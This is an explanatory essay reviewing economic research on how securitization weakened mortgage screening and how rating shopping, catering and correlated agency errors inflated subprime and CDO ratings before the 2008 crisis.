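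The models also influenced which assets went into the pools. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite a finance textbook's claim that strict requirements based on Moody's diversity score led CDO managers to buy bonds from other sectors. That may help explain the aircraft leases and manufactured-housing loans in the early ABS CDOs.

### Lending to the file

A lender that sells its loans is in a similar position, because the buyer pays for what the loan file shows. The main entries are the borrower's FICO score, calculated from their credit history, and the loan-to-value ratio, the loan divided by the price of the house. Economists call this hard information. A loan officer can also learn things that are hard to document, such as that the borrower's employer is about to close or that the appraiser inflated the value of the house. This soft information takes time to collect, and a distant investor can't check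 it.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) modeled this choice in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*. A lender that will keep a loan gains by investigating doubtful applicants, since it avoids the ones who won't repay. A lender that will sell the loan gets a price based on hard information alone, so it would bear the cost of investigating and get nothing for it. Investors in the model expect the lender to stop investigating, so they pay less for the loans, but the lower price gives the lender no reason to start again.

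They tested this on American subprime mortgages that lenders made and securitized between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30 percent to almost 85 percent. FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios alone explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Rates also grew closer together among borrowers with similar scores, about three times as fast for scores below 600, where a loan officer's private judgment should matter most.

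They then built a default model of the kind the agencies used, fitted it to loans from 1997 to 2000, and used it to predict which later loans would default within two years. Its inputs were the FICO score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and the level of paperwork. The prediction error was the actual default rate minus the predicted one. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent defaulted and the average error was 7.8 percentage points, so the model predicted fewer than half of the defaults. The errors were larger for loans made in 2005 and 2006, as the table shows.

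| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 loans | Model refitted each year | Refitted, with later house prices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 points | 8.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 2006 | 25.5 points | 15.1 points | 6.1 points |

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for low-documentation loans. As a control, the authors fitted the model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitization was still fairly low. The average error was close to zero.

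Falling house prices could also explain the error. To control for them, the last column of the table uses the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no forecaster could have known. Around half of the error remained. Some of that may still come from the housing bust, because a model fitted mostly to years of rising prices has little evidence about what borrowers do when prices fall. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, which is better evidence that falling prices were not the only cause. National house prices did not fall below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, so prices were higher two years after those loans were made.

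Interest rates for borrowers with the same credit score bunched together. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that cheap money from investors let lenders take on riskier people. In that case, rates should have spread out, with the riskier borrowers paying more.

Rajan and colleagues describe their result as a case of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship measured under one set of rules can break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. In 1998, a loan officer had probably also looked into a borrower with a score of 620. By 2006, lenders had often checked much less about a borrower with the same score, but the agencies' models treated the two borrowers alike. The average score in the sample even rose, from 611 to 636. In the version published in 2015, Rajan and colleagues say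 that lenders had an incentive to make loans that rated high on the reported characteristics even if unreported ones pointed to a worse borrower. S&P raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent in November 2007, too late for the bonds it had already graded.

### The 620 cutoff

A ten-year trend can have many causes, so economists looked for something closer to an experiment. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) used a rule of thumb in the mortgage market. By its account, investors were much more willing to buy loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620 than loans to borrowers just below. A borrower who scores 621 is about as risky as one who scores 619, and if anything slightly safer, but the loans just above the line defaulted more often. The paper concluded that lenders had checked those borrowers less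 carefully because they expected to sell the loans. It found the effect only where a borrower's creditworthiness depended on soft information, meaning information that is hard to reduce to a number.

The data covered only securitized loans, so they could show that defaults jumped at 620 but not whether the chance of selling a loan jumped there too.

In 2011, Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* traced the cutoff instead to the underwriting guidelines that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave to lenders. In the 1990s the two companies had released research showing that about half of defaults were associated with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. If lenders responded by screening applicants below 620 more carefully, they would have turned away more of the bad risks there. Borrowers who got loans with a score of 619 would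 then default less than those with a score of 621, even at a bank that kept every loan it made. Using data on individual loans, Bubb and Kaufman found cutoffs where the number of loans and the default rate both jumped while the share of loans securitized did not.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) returned to the question in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, with data that included loans banks had kept. They reported that securitization had affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans through both the share of loans that lenders sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, still held that we can't use cutoffs to determine whether securitization made lenders careless.

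Bubb and Kaufman's objection seems right about the jump in defaults at 620. If loans on one side of the line are no easier to sell, ease of sale can't explain why they default more. The case that selling loans made lenders less careful then depends on the 2012 data and on the work of Rajan and his co-authors, whose sample also contains only securitized loans. But Bubb and Kaufman still conclude that the large securitizers could, to some extent, regulate how lenders screened borrowers. In both accounts, how carefully a lender screened a borrower depended on which side of a published cutoff the borrower's credit score fell.

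### The best of several opinions

A bank could also choose among rating agencies without changing its product. Skreta and Veldkamp show that this can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest and right on average.

In their model, a security has a true value that investors can't see. Each agency's rating equals that value plus a random error, which is as likely to make the rating too low as too high. They measure complexity by the size of a typical error, its standard deviation *s*. The issuer collects ratings privately and decides which to publish.

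If the issuer publishes the better of two opinions, the amount by which it is too high on average follows from a short calculation. The larger of two errors equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is zero over many deals. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the gap between them has a standard deviation of *s* × sqrt(2), and its average size, ignoring the sign, is sqrt(2 ÷ π) times that. Half of the result is:

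Average overstatement, best of two = s ÷ sqrt(π) ≈ 0.56 × s

The same kind of calculation for the best of three ratings gives 3*s* ÷ (2 × sqrt(π)), or about 0.85 × *s*. The last two columns below apply these results to a simple bond, which agencies typically misrate by a quarter of a notch, and a complex one, which they typically misrate by two notches.

| Opinions collected | Average overstatement | Simple bond | Complex bond |
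|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 × s | 0.1 notches | 1.1 notches |
| 3 | 0.85 × s | 0.2 notches | 1.7 notches |
| 5 | 1.16 × s | 0.3 notches | 2.3 notches |

This would explain why the issuer-pays system, in use since the 1970s, caused little trouble until banks began to sell CDOs. It also means more competition can make ratings less accurate. A fourth or fifth agency gives the issuer another rating to choose from, and the published grade rises if the issuer picks a higher one.

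An issuer sometimes does better by publishing both of its ratings, including the lower one. A second rating reduces investors' uncertainty, and they pay more for a security they are surer about. When the two ratings nearly agree, the higher price can outweigh the small gain from hiding the lower one. As securities become more complex, ratings differ more and hiding the lower one becomes more profitable. At very high complexity, ratings are mostly noise, so investors ignore them and issuers stop buying them. Between those extremes, an issuer may prefer a more complex security because it produces a wider range of ratings to choose from.

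The arithmetic assumes that the agencies' errors are independent, which they were not. If the errors of any two agencies have a correlation of 0.75, every overstatement in the table halves. Shopping neither creates nor removes a mistake that every agency makes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall. Skreta and Veldkamp accept that shared mistakes probably played a part. In their shorter account, *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009), they note that complexity alone would have produced errors in both directions, so an explanation of the crisis needs either a shared mistake or something that filters out the low grades.

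### Why buyers would not notice

A buyer who knew that issuers shopped for ratings could discount each one by the expected overstatement. A more careful buyer would ask why a deal had only one rating and assume that the missing one was bad. Issuers would then have to publish every rating, because hiding a mediocre one would lower the deal's price more than publishing it. Skreta and Veldkamp rule out both responses by assuming that investors take each published rating as unbiased.

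They defend the assumption by arguing that investors had learned how reliable ratings were from decades of simple bonds, on which there was little to gain from shopping for ratings. If the mix of securities changed and investors didn't realise how that affected the ratings, even rational investors would go on trusting them until they had seen enough of the new bonds succeed or fail. This takes a long time because AAA bonds are supposed to fail very rarely, and it takes even longer in a housing boom.

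Some buyers also had no wish to notice that ratings were inflated. Skreta and Veldkamp consider investors whose regulators let them buy only securities above a certain grade. Inflated ratings give these investors more securities to choose from, so they benefit even if they know about the inflation. A bank has a similar interest if its capital requirement falls as the ratings of its securities rise.

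But shopping was not a secret. Benmelech and Dlugosz quote analysts at Wachovia, a large American bank, who discussed it in February 2005. When S&P rated CDOs made of corporate debt, it assumed that companies in different industries had no tendency to default together. The analysts called this "outdated and implausible" and weren't surprised that S&P had the dominant share of the publicly rated market. That December, after updating its criteria, S&P put 35 tranches from 18 deals on a watch list. Only S&P had rated 14 of those deals, and Mark Adelson of the investment bank Nomura thought this was probably a result of shopping.

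In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, an issuer can't tell in advance which agency will be generous. The process here was simpler because the lenient assumption was published, so an issuer could go straight to the agency that had made it.

### A test for shopping

If issuers were hiding bad opinions, a bond with only one rating should be a warning sign, because the issuer may have asked other agencies and not liked the answer. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this with 30,499 tranches bought by ABS CDOs that were issued between 2005 and 2007. They compared each tranche's rating at issue with its rating in January 2008.

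In a comparison of tranches of the same type and year, those with a single rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, and the single-rated tranches that were downgraded fell 2.7 notches further. The raw figures show the opposite pattern, with agencies downgrading 13 percent of tranches with one rating, 16 percent of those with two and 22 percent of those with three. But bonds with three ratings may differ from bonds with one in many other respects.

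The issuer's choice of agency also mattered. In one version of the test, a lone S&P rating added about 17 points to the chance of a downgrade, compared with 8 for a lone Moody's rating and 9 for a lone Fitch rating. S&P gave about 70 percent of all single ratings, but its share fell from around 80 percent in 2004 and 2005 to 44 percent in 2006. This fits Witt's second-hand account that S&P graded mezzanine RMBS more generously before mid-2005. Among tranches that started at AAA, the choice of agency made no measurable difference, but those with only one rating were still downgraded more often.

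In a study of asset-backed securities from 1990 to 2001, Adelson and his colleagues at Nomura had already found that bonds rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded. This suggests that issuers had been shopping for ratings on a smaller scale for years before CDOs arrived.

Shopping of this kind was too rare to explain the collapse. Only 6 percent of the tranches in the sample had a single rating, while 86 percent had two or three and the rest had none. Single ratings were also rarest among CDOs, where Skreta and Veldkamp's model would predict the most shopping. Fewer than 1 percent of CDO tranches had just one rating, compared with 14 percent of RMBS tranches, perhaps because buyers of complicated securities insisted on a second opinion.

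An issuer that needed two ratings could still ask three agencies and drop the harshest. If the agencies' errors were independent, the average of the two ratings it kept would be too high by 0.42 × *s*, half the overstatement from publishing only the best of three. But Moody's and S&P gave the same grade to 70 percent of the tranches they both rated, and the gap between their grades had a standard deviation of 0.9 notches. With gaps that small, the better of the two grades would be only about a third of a notch above their average. The true disagreement was probably larger, since these figures leave out ratings that issuers chose not to publish. But the structured securities that Moody's downgraded in 2008 fell by an average of 5.6 notches, so most of that drop must have come from errors the agencies shared.

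Benmelech and Dlugosz add that an issuer may have pressured the agencies even when two of them published ratings. A bank that can credibly threaten to leave one agency out may get both to loosen their standards, and their ratings would then agree because both were too high.

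## Competition loosens the agencies' own standards, 2004 to 2007

Pressure from banks could inflate ratings across the market only if the agencies accepted less protection against losses than the loans called for. The economist Gary Gorton doubted that they had. He wrote in 2010 that the idea had "never been systematically examined" and that securitization had worked well for 25 years, according to *Ten Years of Evidence*, Griffin's 2020 review of research on the crisis. Several groups of economists were already examining the idea with records of individual deals.

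### Riskier loans, the same protection

Ashcraft and colleagues collected 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, nearly 90 percent of those issued between 2001 and 2007, and matched them to the 12 million loans in their pools. They estimated how risky each pool looked at the time with a simple default model, built from facts the agencies also used, such as credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, paperwork and recent local house prices. They refitted the model for each half-year of deals, using only data that was at least three months old, so the estimates did not rely on hindsight about the bust.

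They then compared each deal's subordination below AAA with its predicted default rate, allowing for excess spread, outside insurance and how many of the loans came from the same states. They called the part of subordination that these factors did not explain "risk-adjusted subordination" and tracked it from quarter to quarter to measure how strict the agencies were.

Risk-adjusted subordination rose from 2001 to the end of 2004, so the agencies were getting stricter. Between the first quarter of 2005 and the second quarter of 2007, it fell by 13 percentage points for subprime deals and 3 points for Alt-A deals. These declines are large compared with average subordination over the whole sample, which was 17.6 percent for subprime deals and 6.9 percent for Alt-A deals. They coincided with the peak of the market, when banks were issuing around 250 deals a quarter.

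The exact size of the fall in standards depends on the default model, but the direction is clear without a regression, because predicted default rates rose sharply in 2006 and 2007 while subordination stayed flat.

Part of the fall in standards may have an innocent explanation. Agencies try not to change ratings with every turn of the economy, a practice called rating through the cycle. An agency that ignored short-term trends in house prices would look too strict while prices rose quickly and too lax once they slowed. Slower price growth accounts for about half of the fall, but standards also fell when Ashcraft and colleagues held price growth constant. Moody's also did not ignore the trend, because its model forecast house prices partly from their recent growth.

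The agencies may also have learned slowly. Early default rates were high for loans from 2001 and 2002 and low for loans from 2003 to 2005. An agency that reacted to old results would have tightened its standards after the first group and loosened them after the second. This explanation requires no bad motive, and the mortgage data cannot rule it out.

### The agencies' claim to have tightened

Michael Kanef, who ran Moody's structured finance group, told the Senate in September 2007 that Moody's had seen the loans getting riskier and had responded by raising its loss expectations and the protection it required by about 30 percent between 2003 and 2006. The figures for subprime deals in Ashcraft and colleagues' sample support his account. Where agencies disagreed, those figures use the strictest agency's grades.

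| Subprime deals | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average subordination below AAA | 13.9% | 16.5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Loans with little or no paperwork | 33.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% | 46.0% | 45.1% |
| House price growth over the previous year | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Median excess spread | 5.8% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Deals with outside bond insurance | 18.7% | 19.2% | 9.2% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

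Average subordination rose by about 40 percent from 2003 to 2006, more than Kanef claimed, but almost all of the increase had come by 2005. Over the next two years, house price growth slowed from 17.7 to 3 percent, but the agencies asked for almost no additional subordination. Kanef's figure compares only the start and end of the period, so it doesn't show that the agencies first tightened their standards and then stopped keeping up with the risk.

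Other protections also shrank. The median excess spread halved between 2003 and 2006, and the share of deals with insurance fell by two-thirds, so total protection grew by less than subordination did. But Ashcraft and colleagues attribute only a small part of the fall in standards after 2004 to these changes. In Alt-A deals, subordination rose only from 6.3 to 7.2 percent of the pool between 2003 and 2006, while the share of loans with little or no paperwork rose from 64.5 to 77.4 percent.

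Kanef and Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, also argued that hardly anyone had foreseen how far the housing market would fall. Ashcraft and colleagues could test this defence by comparing deals issued in the same quarter, which all went through the same national slump. The ratings were informative, since the deals for which the agencies required more subordination generally had more early defaults. But the agencies had not made full use of the loan files. Of two deals with the same subordination, the one with a 10 percent higher predicted default rate had 8 to 15 percent more of its loans in default after a year.

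The simple default model also predicted early defaults better than the agencies' subordination did in almost every year. Among subprime deals from 2005, features such as insurance and interest rates explained 3 percent of the variation in early defaults. Adding subordination raised that to 15 percent, while adding the model's prediction instead raised it to 45 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the model, which was built to predict defaults within a year, while a rating covers the whole life of a bond. But the agencies had more data and could also judge the lenders.

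Deals with many low-documentation loans did worse still, even after accounting for their predicted default rates. This fits Skreta and Veldkamp's argument that ratings are most inflated on securities that are hard to judge, and the finding by Rajan and his co-authors that the borrowers behind such loans were becoming riskier in ways the loan files did not show.

Both weaknesses appear in every year's deals from 2001 onward, including years when the bonds performed well. The agencies were underweighting some risks before the boom reached its height, so competition in 2005 cannot be the whole explanation.

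### Grades above the model

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the final ratings S&P gave 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 with the results of S&P's own main model. Ashcraft and colleagues had to build their own benchmark. The 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's study first checked S&P's model against a simple Gaussian copula simulation of the same deals. The AAA shares from the two had a correlation of 0.82, so S&P's model was fairly conventional. The model's AAA shares and the shares S&P actually granted had a correlation of only 0.49.

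According to the draft, the share of a deal that S&P rated AAA was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than its model allowed, and 84 percent of S&P's adjustments to the model's result were upward. The published version adds that the adjustments grew over time.

S&P made the largest upward adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, 42.6 percent of the deal could be AAA under the model, and S&P granted 69.4 percent. On a $500 million CDO, that would turn $213 million of AAA bonds into $347 million. In the top fifth, where S&P granted 85.3 percent, the adjustment was about zero. The adjustments made CDOs with different assets look more alike to a buyer who saw only the size of the AAA tranche.

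Griffin and Tang found a second departure from S&P's stated method. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA CDOs met only the looser default limit that S&P had published for AA. According to the draft of their paper, using the looser limit added 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA share, and from about 1 April 2007 most new deals met the AAA limit exactly. Taking both departures together, they conclude in the published version that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

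In addition to its main model, S&P ran a separate cash-flow test on most tranches, according to an early draft of *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012). The test took account of excess spread and the timing of defaults, and a deal with a lot of excess spread could reasonably support a larger AAA tranche than the main model implied. But Griffin and Tang found that excess spread did not explain the adjustments to the main model's results, and neither did insurance or the CDO manager's experience.

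Deals with larger upward adjustments suffered worse downgrades through July 2009, which suggests that the analysts were not simply correcting the model's errors. The fact that weaker deals got larger adjustments is not enough to show this. If the model made random errors and the analysts corrected them, the deals it had scored too low would also get the largest upward adjustments.

That evidence has a weakness too, because the agencies themselves made the downgrades. If S&P went back to its model after the crisis began, the deals it had adjusted most would be downgraded the most, however their assets performed. The downgrades show that S&P did not stand by its adjustments, but they are weaker evidence that the model was right.

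### Shopping or catering

An agency may adjust a rating upward because an analyst is optimistic or because it wants to win a deal. Loosening a grade to match a competitor or keep a client is called rating catering. Rating shopping, in which an issuer chooses the agency offering the best grade, can happen without any loosening. Bankers could provoke catering by telling one agency what another had provisionally offered, and Witt told the crisis commission that bankers readily threatened to drop an agency.

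The finished version of that paper, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), starts from the different predictions of the two explanations. If issuers shop among honest agencies, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with one, because it has passed two independent checks. If agencies cater to issuers, the second AAA may only copy the first and give investors no new information.

A study examined 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Of the AAA tranches rated by Moody's or S&P, 84.7 percent by value had ratings from both. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA 96.3 percent of the time. Investors accepted lower yields on tranches with two ratings, but AAA tranches rated by both agencies defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

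Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite, that agencies downgraded bonds with a single rating more often. But they looked at the bonds that CDOs bought, mostly before the worst of the downgrades, while Griffin and colleagues looked at tranches of the CDOs themselves. Ashcraft and colleagues also found unexpectedly high early defaults among subprime mortgage deals with a single rating, but only about five of their subprime deals, or 0.3 percent, had just one.

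The default result is evidence against pure shopping, but it does not prove catering, because issuers chose how many ratings to buy and may have bought a second one for deals that would otherwise have been hard to sell. Griffin and colleagues therefore examined how the agencies had reached their grades, using 716 CDOs for which the researchers had both agencies' assumptions.

The agencies made different assumptions about the same deals. Their estimates of default probability differed by 30.3 percent on average, and their default correlations by 57.2 percent. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions into a single model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by 10.5 percent. In the actual deals, however, the agencies' AAA tranches were usually identical in size, so the disagreement must have been removed at some point between the assumptions and the ratings.

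When the two agencies disagreed, the stricter one usually moved toward the more lenient one. When Moody's assessment supported an AAA share 10 percentage points larger than S&P's, S&P added 7 points to its own model's result. For example, if Moody's assessment supported an 80 percent AAA tranche and S&P's supported 70 percent, S&P would typically end up at about 77 percent. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same amount, Moody's added 3.5 points.

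The agencies had published their criteria before any particular deal came in, so the gap between their assumptions did not depend on how keen either was to win that deal, which makes it a fairly clean measure of competitive pressure. The adjustments at both agencies predicted later downgrades, and the agency that had privately assessed a deal as riskier went on to downgrade it further. This is evidence against another explanation, that Moody's leniency tended to coincide with good features that S&P's model missed and its analysts noticed, because deals adjusted for that reason should have held up well. As before, the evidence is weakened by the fact that downgrades are the agencies' own decisions. Here, though, it supports the charge of catering, because an agency that returns to its original, harsher view once the deal has closed probably never gave that view up.

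Catering can also spread one agency's error to the others, because each may adopt the most lenient assumption among them. Two matching AAA ratings could therefore rest on the same mistake, so buyers were wrong to treat them as independent confirmation.

Work on other securities supports this. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth lowered the quality of Moody's and S&P's corporate bond ratings, and they found no sign of ratings shopping in that market. Griffin's review cites a study by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou in which Moody's ratings became more favourable relative to S&P's after Moody's went public in 2000. It also cites Griffin's earlier work with Tang, which found that S&P used more favourable assumptions when rating new deals than when monitoring existing ones. Griffin is firmly on one side of this debate and, as the review discloses, has been a paid consultant to the Justice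 Department on its cases against the agencies.

### Better terms for bigger clients

If agencies bent their standards to keep business, the largest clients should have gained the most. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested this on non-agency mortgage bonds issued between 2000 and 2006, classing issuers as large or small by their market share in the previous year. In 2000, the median deal in each group was just over 96 percent AAA. The AAA share then fell in both groups, but less for large issuers, and the gap was widest in 2006.

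The comparison of AAA shares has a flaw, as He and colleagues point out. They could not fully observe the quality of the loans, and an issuer that expects lenient grades may put worse loans into its deals. Its AAA share would then look normal even though the loans were worse than they appeared.

He and colleagues looked at prices, which reflect what investors thought of the bonds. From 2004 to 2006, bonds from large issuers had yield spreads about 10 percent higher than similar bonds with the same grade from small issuers, or roughly 0.15 percentage points a year on an average spread of 1.47. The difference was not significant in other years. By April 2009, prices of the large issuers' boom-year bonds had fallen about 10 percent further than those of the small issuers. For AAA bonds, this difference in price declines did not hold when they controlled for the identity of each issuer.

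Some investors in mortgage bonds therefore suspected that ratings were inflated, contrary to the assumption in Skreta and Veldkamp's model. But the extra yield they demanded was small, at 0.15 percentage points a year, or less than 1 percent of a bond's value over five years. Market prices in April 2009 were panic prices that overstated many eventual losses, so the comparison is rough. CDO investors seem to have noticed less, since Griffin and colleagues found that neither the agencies' adjustments nor their disagreements affected yields when the deals were sold.

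According to Griffin's review, Efing and Hau measured how much business each bank gave each agency and found that agencies gave more favourable ratings to the banks that brought them more. This is better evidence of the agencies' motive than issuer size, because a large issuer might have had better lawyers, or staff who knew the models better. The review also cites evidence that issuers that employed more former agency staff got more inflated ratings.

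### Reputation in a boom

A rating agency sells its credibility, so it should hesitate to spend it on one client. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled when that restraint fails. In their model, as Ashcraft and colleagues summarise it, an agency learns privately how good a security is and can report this truthfully or not. An inflated report brings in more fees now, and costs the agency its reputation if investors find out. In simplified form, the agency gains from inflating a grade when:

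Extra fees now > chance of being found out × value of the business lost

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency has a 10 percent chance of being caught inflating its grades and would then lose $200 million in future profit. The expected cost of inflating is $20 million. If strict grading costs the agency $10 million a year in lost deals, it is better off staying strict. A boom that raises that loss to $40 million makes inflating more profitable, even though the agency's character and models haven't changed. A second agency strengthens the incentive to inflate, because an issuer unhappy with a strict agency can take the deal to its competitor.

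The agencies' financial stake in ratings rose during the boom. According to He and colleagues, Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006, and at the peak it earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products, compared with 32 percent from corporate bonds. A boom also temporarily lowers the chance that lax ratings will be found out, since borrowers in trouble can sell their houses at a profit.

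Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet studied reputation over a longer period. In their model, some agencies always tell the truth, others lie when it is profitable, and an agency can switch between the two types. Once complex products bring in a large enough share of income, there is always some chance that a dishonest agency will be too lax. In some versions of the model, standards move in cycles as an agency builds trust and then uses it up.

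Both models fit the fall in standards from 2005 to 2007 better than they fit the earlier years. The number of subprime deals in Ashcraft and colleagues' sample rose from 63 in 2001 to 286 in 2004, so fees were already growing fast while the agencies were getting stricter. A reputation cycle, in which the agencies first earned trust in a young market, could produce that sequence, but none of these deal studies tests for one. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro suggest a less sinister mechanism, in which ratings get worse in a boom because banks and agencies compete for the same analysts. This matches Witt's complaint that investment banks kept hiring his best people.

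These models assume that investors want to know how safe a bond is. Opp, Opp and Harris assume that they also want the rating itself, because regulators reward them for holding highly rated bonds. Under the 2001 capital rule, a bank needed only a fifth as much capital for AAA bonds as for BBB ones, so it might pay more for a AAA bond even if it knew the rating was generous. In the paper's model, once the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops investigating the bonds and profits by giving out high ratings. Its reputation is then at less risk, because its customers still get the regulatory advantage they paid for.

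The 2001 rule was already in force while the agencies were getting stricter, so it cannot by itself explain why standards began to fall in 2005. A July 2004 rule fits the timing better. It let banks keep securitized assets in off-balance-sheet companies, financed with short-term debt, with no capital requirement. He and colleagues found that mortgage bonds issued by banks and thrifts after that rule had yields about 15 percent higher than average, which suggests that investors trusted those bonds' ratings less. The difference between large and small issuers remained after they controlled for this, so regulation and the bargaining power of big clients probably both contributed to the damage.

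## How one set of errors reached the whole financial system, 2004 to 2007

A few generous ratings would not have caused a banking crisis. An investor who owns bonds from many deals expects some to be worse than their grades and some better. In a large enough portfolio these mistakes should roughly cancel, but only if they are unrelated.

### Why the errors did not cancel

Suppose an agency's estimate of the loss on a mortgage pool is typically off by *s*, and its errors on any two pools have a correlation of *c*. Over *n* pools, the typical error in the average estimate is:

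Error in the average = s × sqrt(c + (1 − c) ÷ n)

If *s* is 3 percentage points and the errors are unrelated (*c* = 0), an investor with 100 pools faces an average error of 0.3 points. If *c* is 0.5, the average error is 2.1 points, and buying thousands more pools would hardly reduce it. Shopping and catering made matters worse by pushing the errors in one direction.

The errors were related partly because the agencies' models were so alike. Cordell, Huang and Williams (2012), in *Collateral Damage*, identified 727 ABS CDOs issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion, and tested whether losses on the AAA tranches depended on which agencies had rated them. They found no significant difference among the combinations of agencies that covered 94 percent of the rated tranches, and took this as a sign that the models were similar. Catering could have produced the same result, since it also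 left the agencies with matching grades. The agencies also rated CDOs one deal at a time, so they had little opportunity to notice how many deals relied on the same bonds.

The assets were alike too. The agencies rewarded each RMBS for spreading its loans across the country, so every RMBS held much the same national mix. They also gave CDOs credit for buying RMBS from different dealers, which would have made sense if each dealer's loans came from a different region. But adding more RMBS did not change a CDO's geographic mix, as Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. told the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*The Madness*, a chapter of its 2011 report). Most subprime deals also contained recently made loans, so the RMBS in a new CDO tended to date from the same point in the housing cycle.

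These bonds all depended on house prices. Analysts at Lehman Brothers calculated in April 2005 that the cushion protecting new BBB subprime bonds from losses was suited to house prices rising 5 to 8 percent a year for the life of the loans. The bonds could therefore be in danger even if prices did not fall.

In early 2007, forecasters generally expected subprime pools to lose 3 to 5 percent. On average, a pool loss of 8 percent would wipe out the BBB bonds, while the AAA bonds in the same deals were safe up to 23 percent. The lower AAA tranches of a mezzanine CDO had a similar cushion of 25 percent, but the CDO's assets were BBB bonds. Suppose each BBB bond starts to lose money when its pool loses 4 percent and has nothing left at 8 percent. If every pool loses 5 percent, every BBB bond loses a quarter of its value, and the CDO's cushion is gone. At 8 percent, the whole CDO is worthless.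 Two AAA bonds with nearly the same cushion could therefore fail at very different points in a housing slump.

### The loop

BBB bonds made up only about 3 percent of the subprime bonds issued between 1998 and 2007, but banks had trouble selling them. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, Joe Donovan, a Credit Suisse banker, told an industry conference that bankers had offered BBB bonds at attractive yields and nobody had bought them. "So we created the investor," he said, meaning the CDO.

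A CDO manager earned fees based on the size of the CDO, so managers were willing to pay high prices for BBB bonds to fill it. The agencies then rated most of the new structure AAA. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer (2012), in *Lemons and CDOs*, found that S&P had given a AAA to about 30 percent of the securities inside the CDOs in their sample, but to more than 80 percent of the bonds that those CDOs issued. (This ignores bond insurance, which supported some of the deals.)

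The CDO's own mezzanine tranches were also hard to sell, so banks packaged them into other CDOs too. Those CDOs took in between 58 and 74 percent, by value, of the CDO bonds rated from AA to BBB. The commission found that dealers were generally left holding the rest. If so, outside investors bought almost none of the CDO bonds rated below AAA, as Cordell and his co-authors point out.

The table uses their figures, in billions of dollars. The last two columns are grouped by the year in which banks issued the subprime bonds, and the final column totals all CDO positions in those bonds, regardless of when the CDO was created.

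| Year | ABS CDOs issued | Part of those CDOs made of swaps | BBB subprime bonds issued | CDO positions in those BBB bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 2001 | 14.9 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2002 | 17.5 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 2003 | 25.6 | 0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 2004 | 58.6 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| 2005 | 108.9 | 19.2 | 18.6 | 55.2 |
| 2006 | 231.7 | 95.8 | 18.1 | 46.2 |
| 2007 | 176.8 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

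CDO issuance more than doubled in 2006, as house prices stalled and other investors pulled back. Fortune's *How banks super charged the bubble* (2010) reports that CDOs replaced those investors as buyers, which let Wall Street keep selling mortgage debt.

CDOs also displaced more careful buyers. In the 1990s, insurance companies bought many of these bonds, and specialist bond insurers studied the deals before guaranteeing them. CDO managers outbid such buyers and mostly relied on the ratings. Wing Chau, who managed CDOs for Merrill Lynch, told the commission that the ratings' stability and consistency had lulled him and many other investors into a sense of comfort.

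A manager who relies on the grade can improve a deal by buying the bonds with the highest yields for their grade. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer found that CDOs held higher-yielding bonds, and that the agencies later downgraded these bonds at least twice as severely as bonds with the same original rating that no CDO had bought. After allowing for yield and other visible features, the downgrades were still 50 to 90 percent more severe. This was a second round of blind selection, by managers rather than banks.

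CDO demand also made mortgage credit cheaper, though the direct effect was probably small. Bonds rated AA, A or BBB made up about 15 percent of subprime issuance. If CDOs lowered their yields by a full percentage point, the average cost of funding a deal would fall by only 0.15 points. Coval and colleagues argue that AAA investors, who supplied most of the money, also accepted yields that were too low. CDOs mattered more because they made deals possible at all. One $500 million CDO filled with BBB subprime bonds bought the BBB tranches of about 15 deals of $1 billion each, so each new CDO helped make possible many billions of dollars in home loans.

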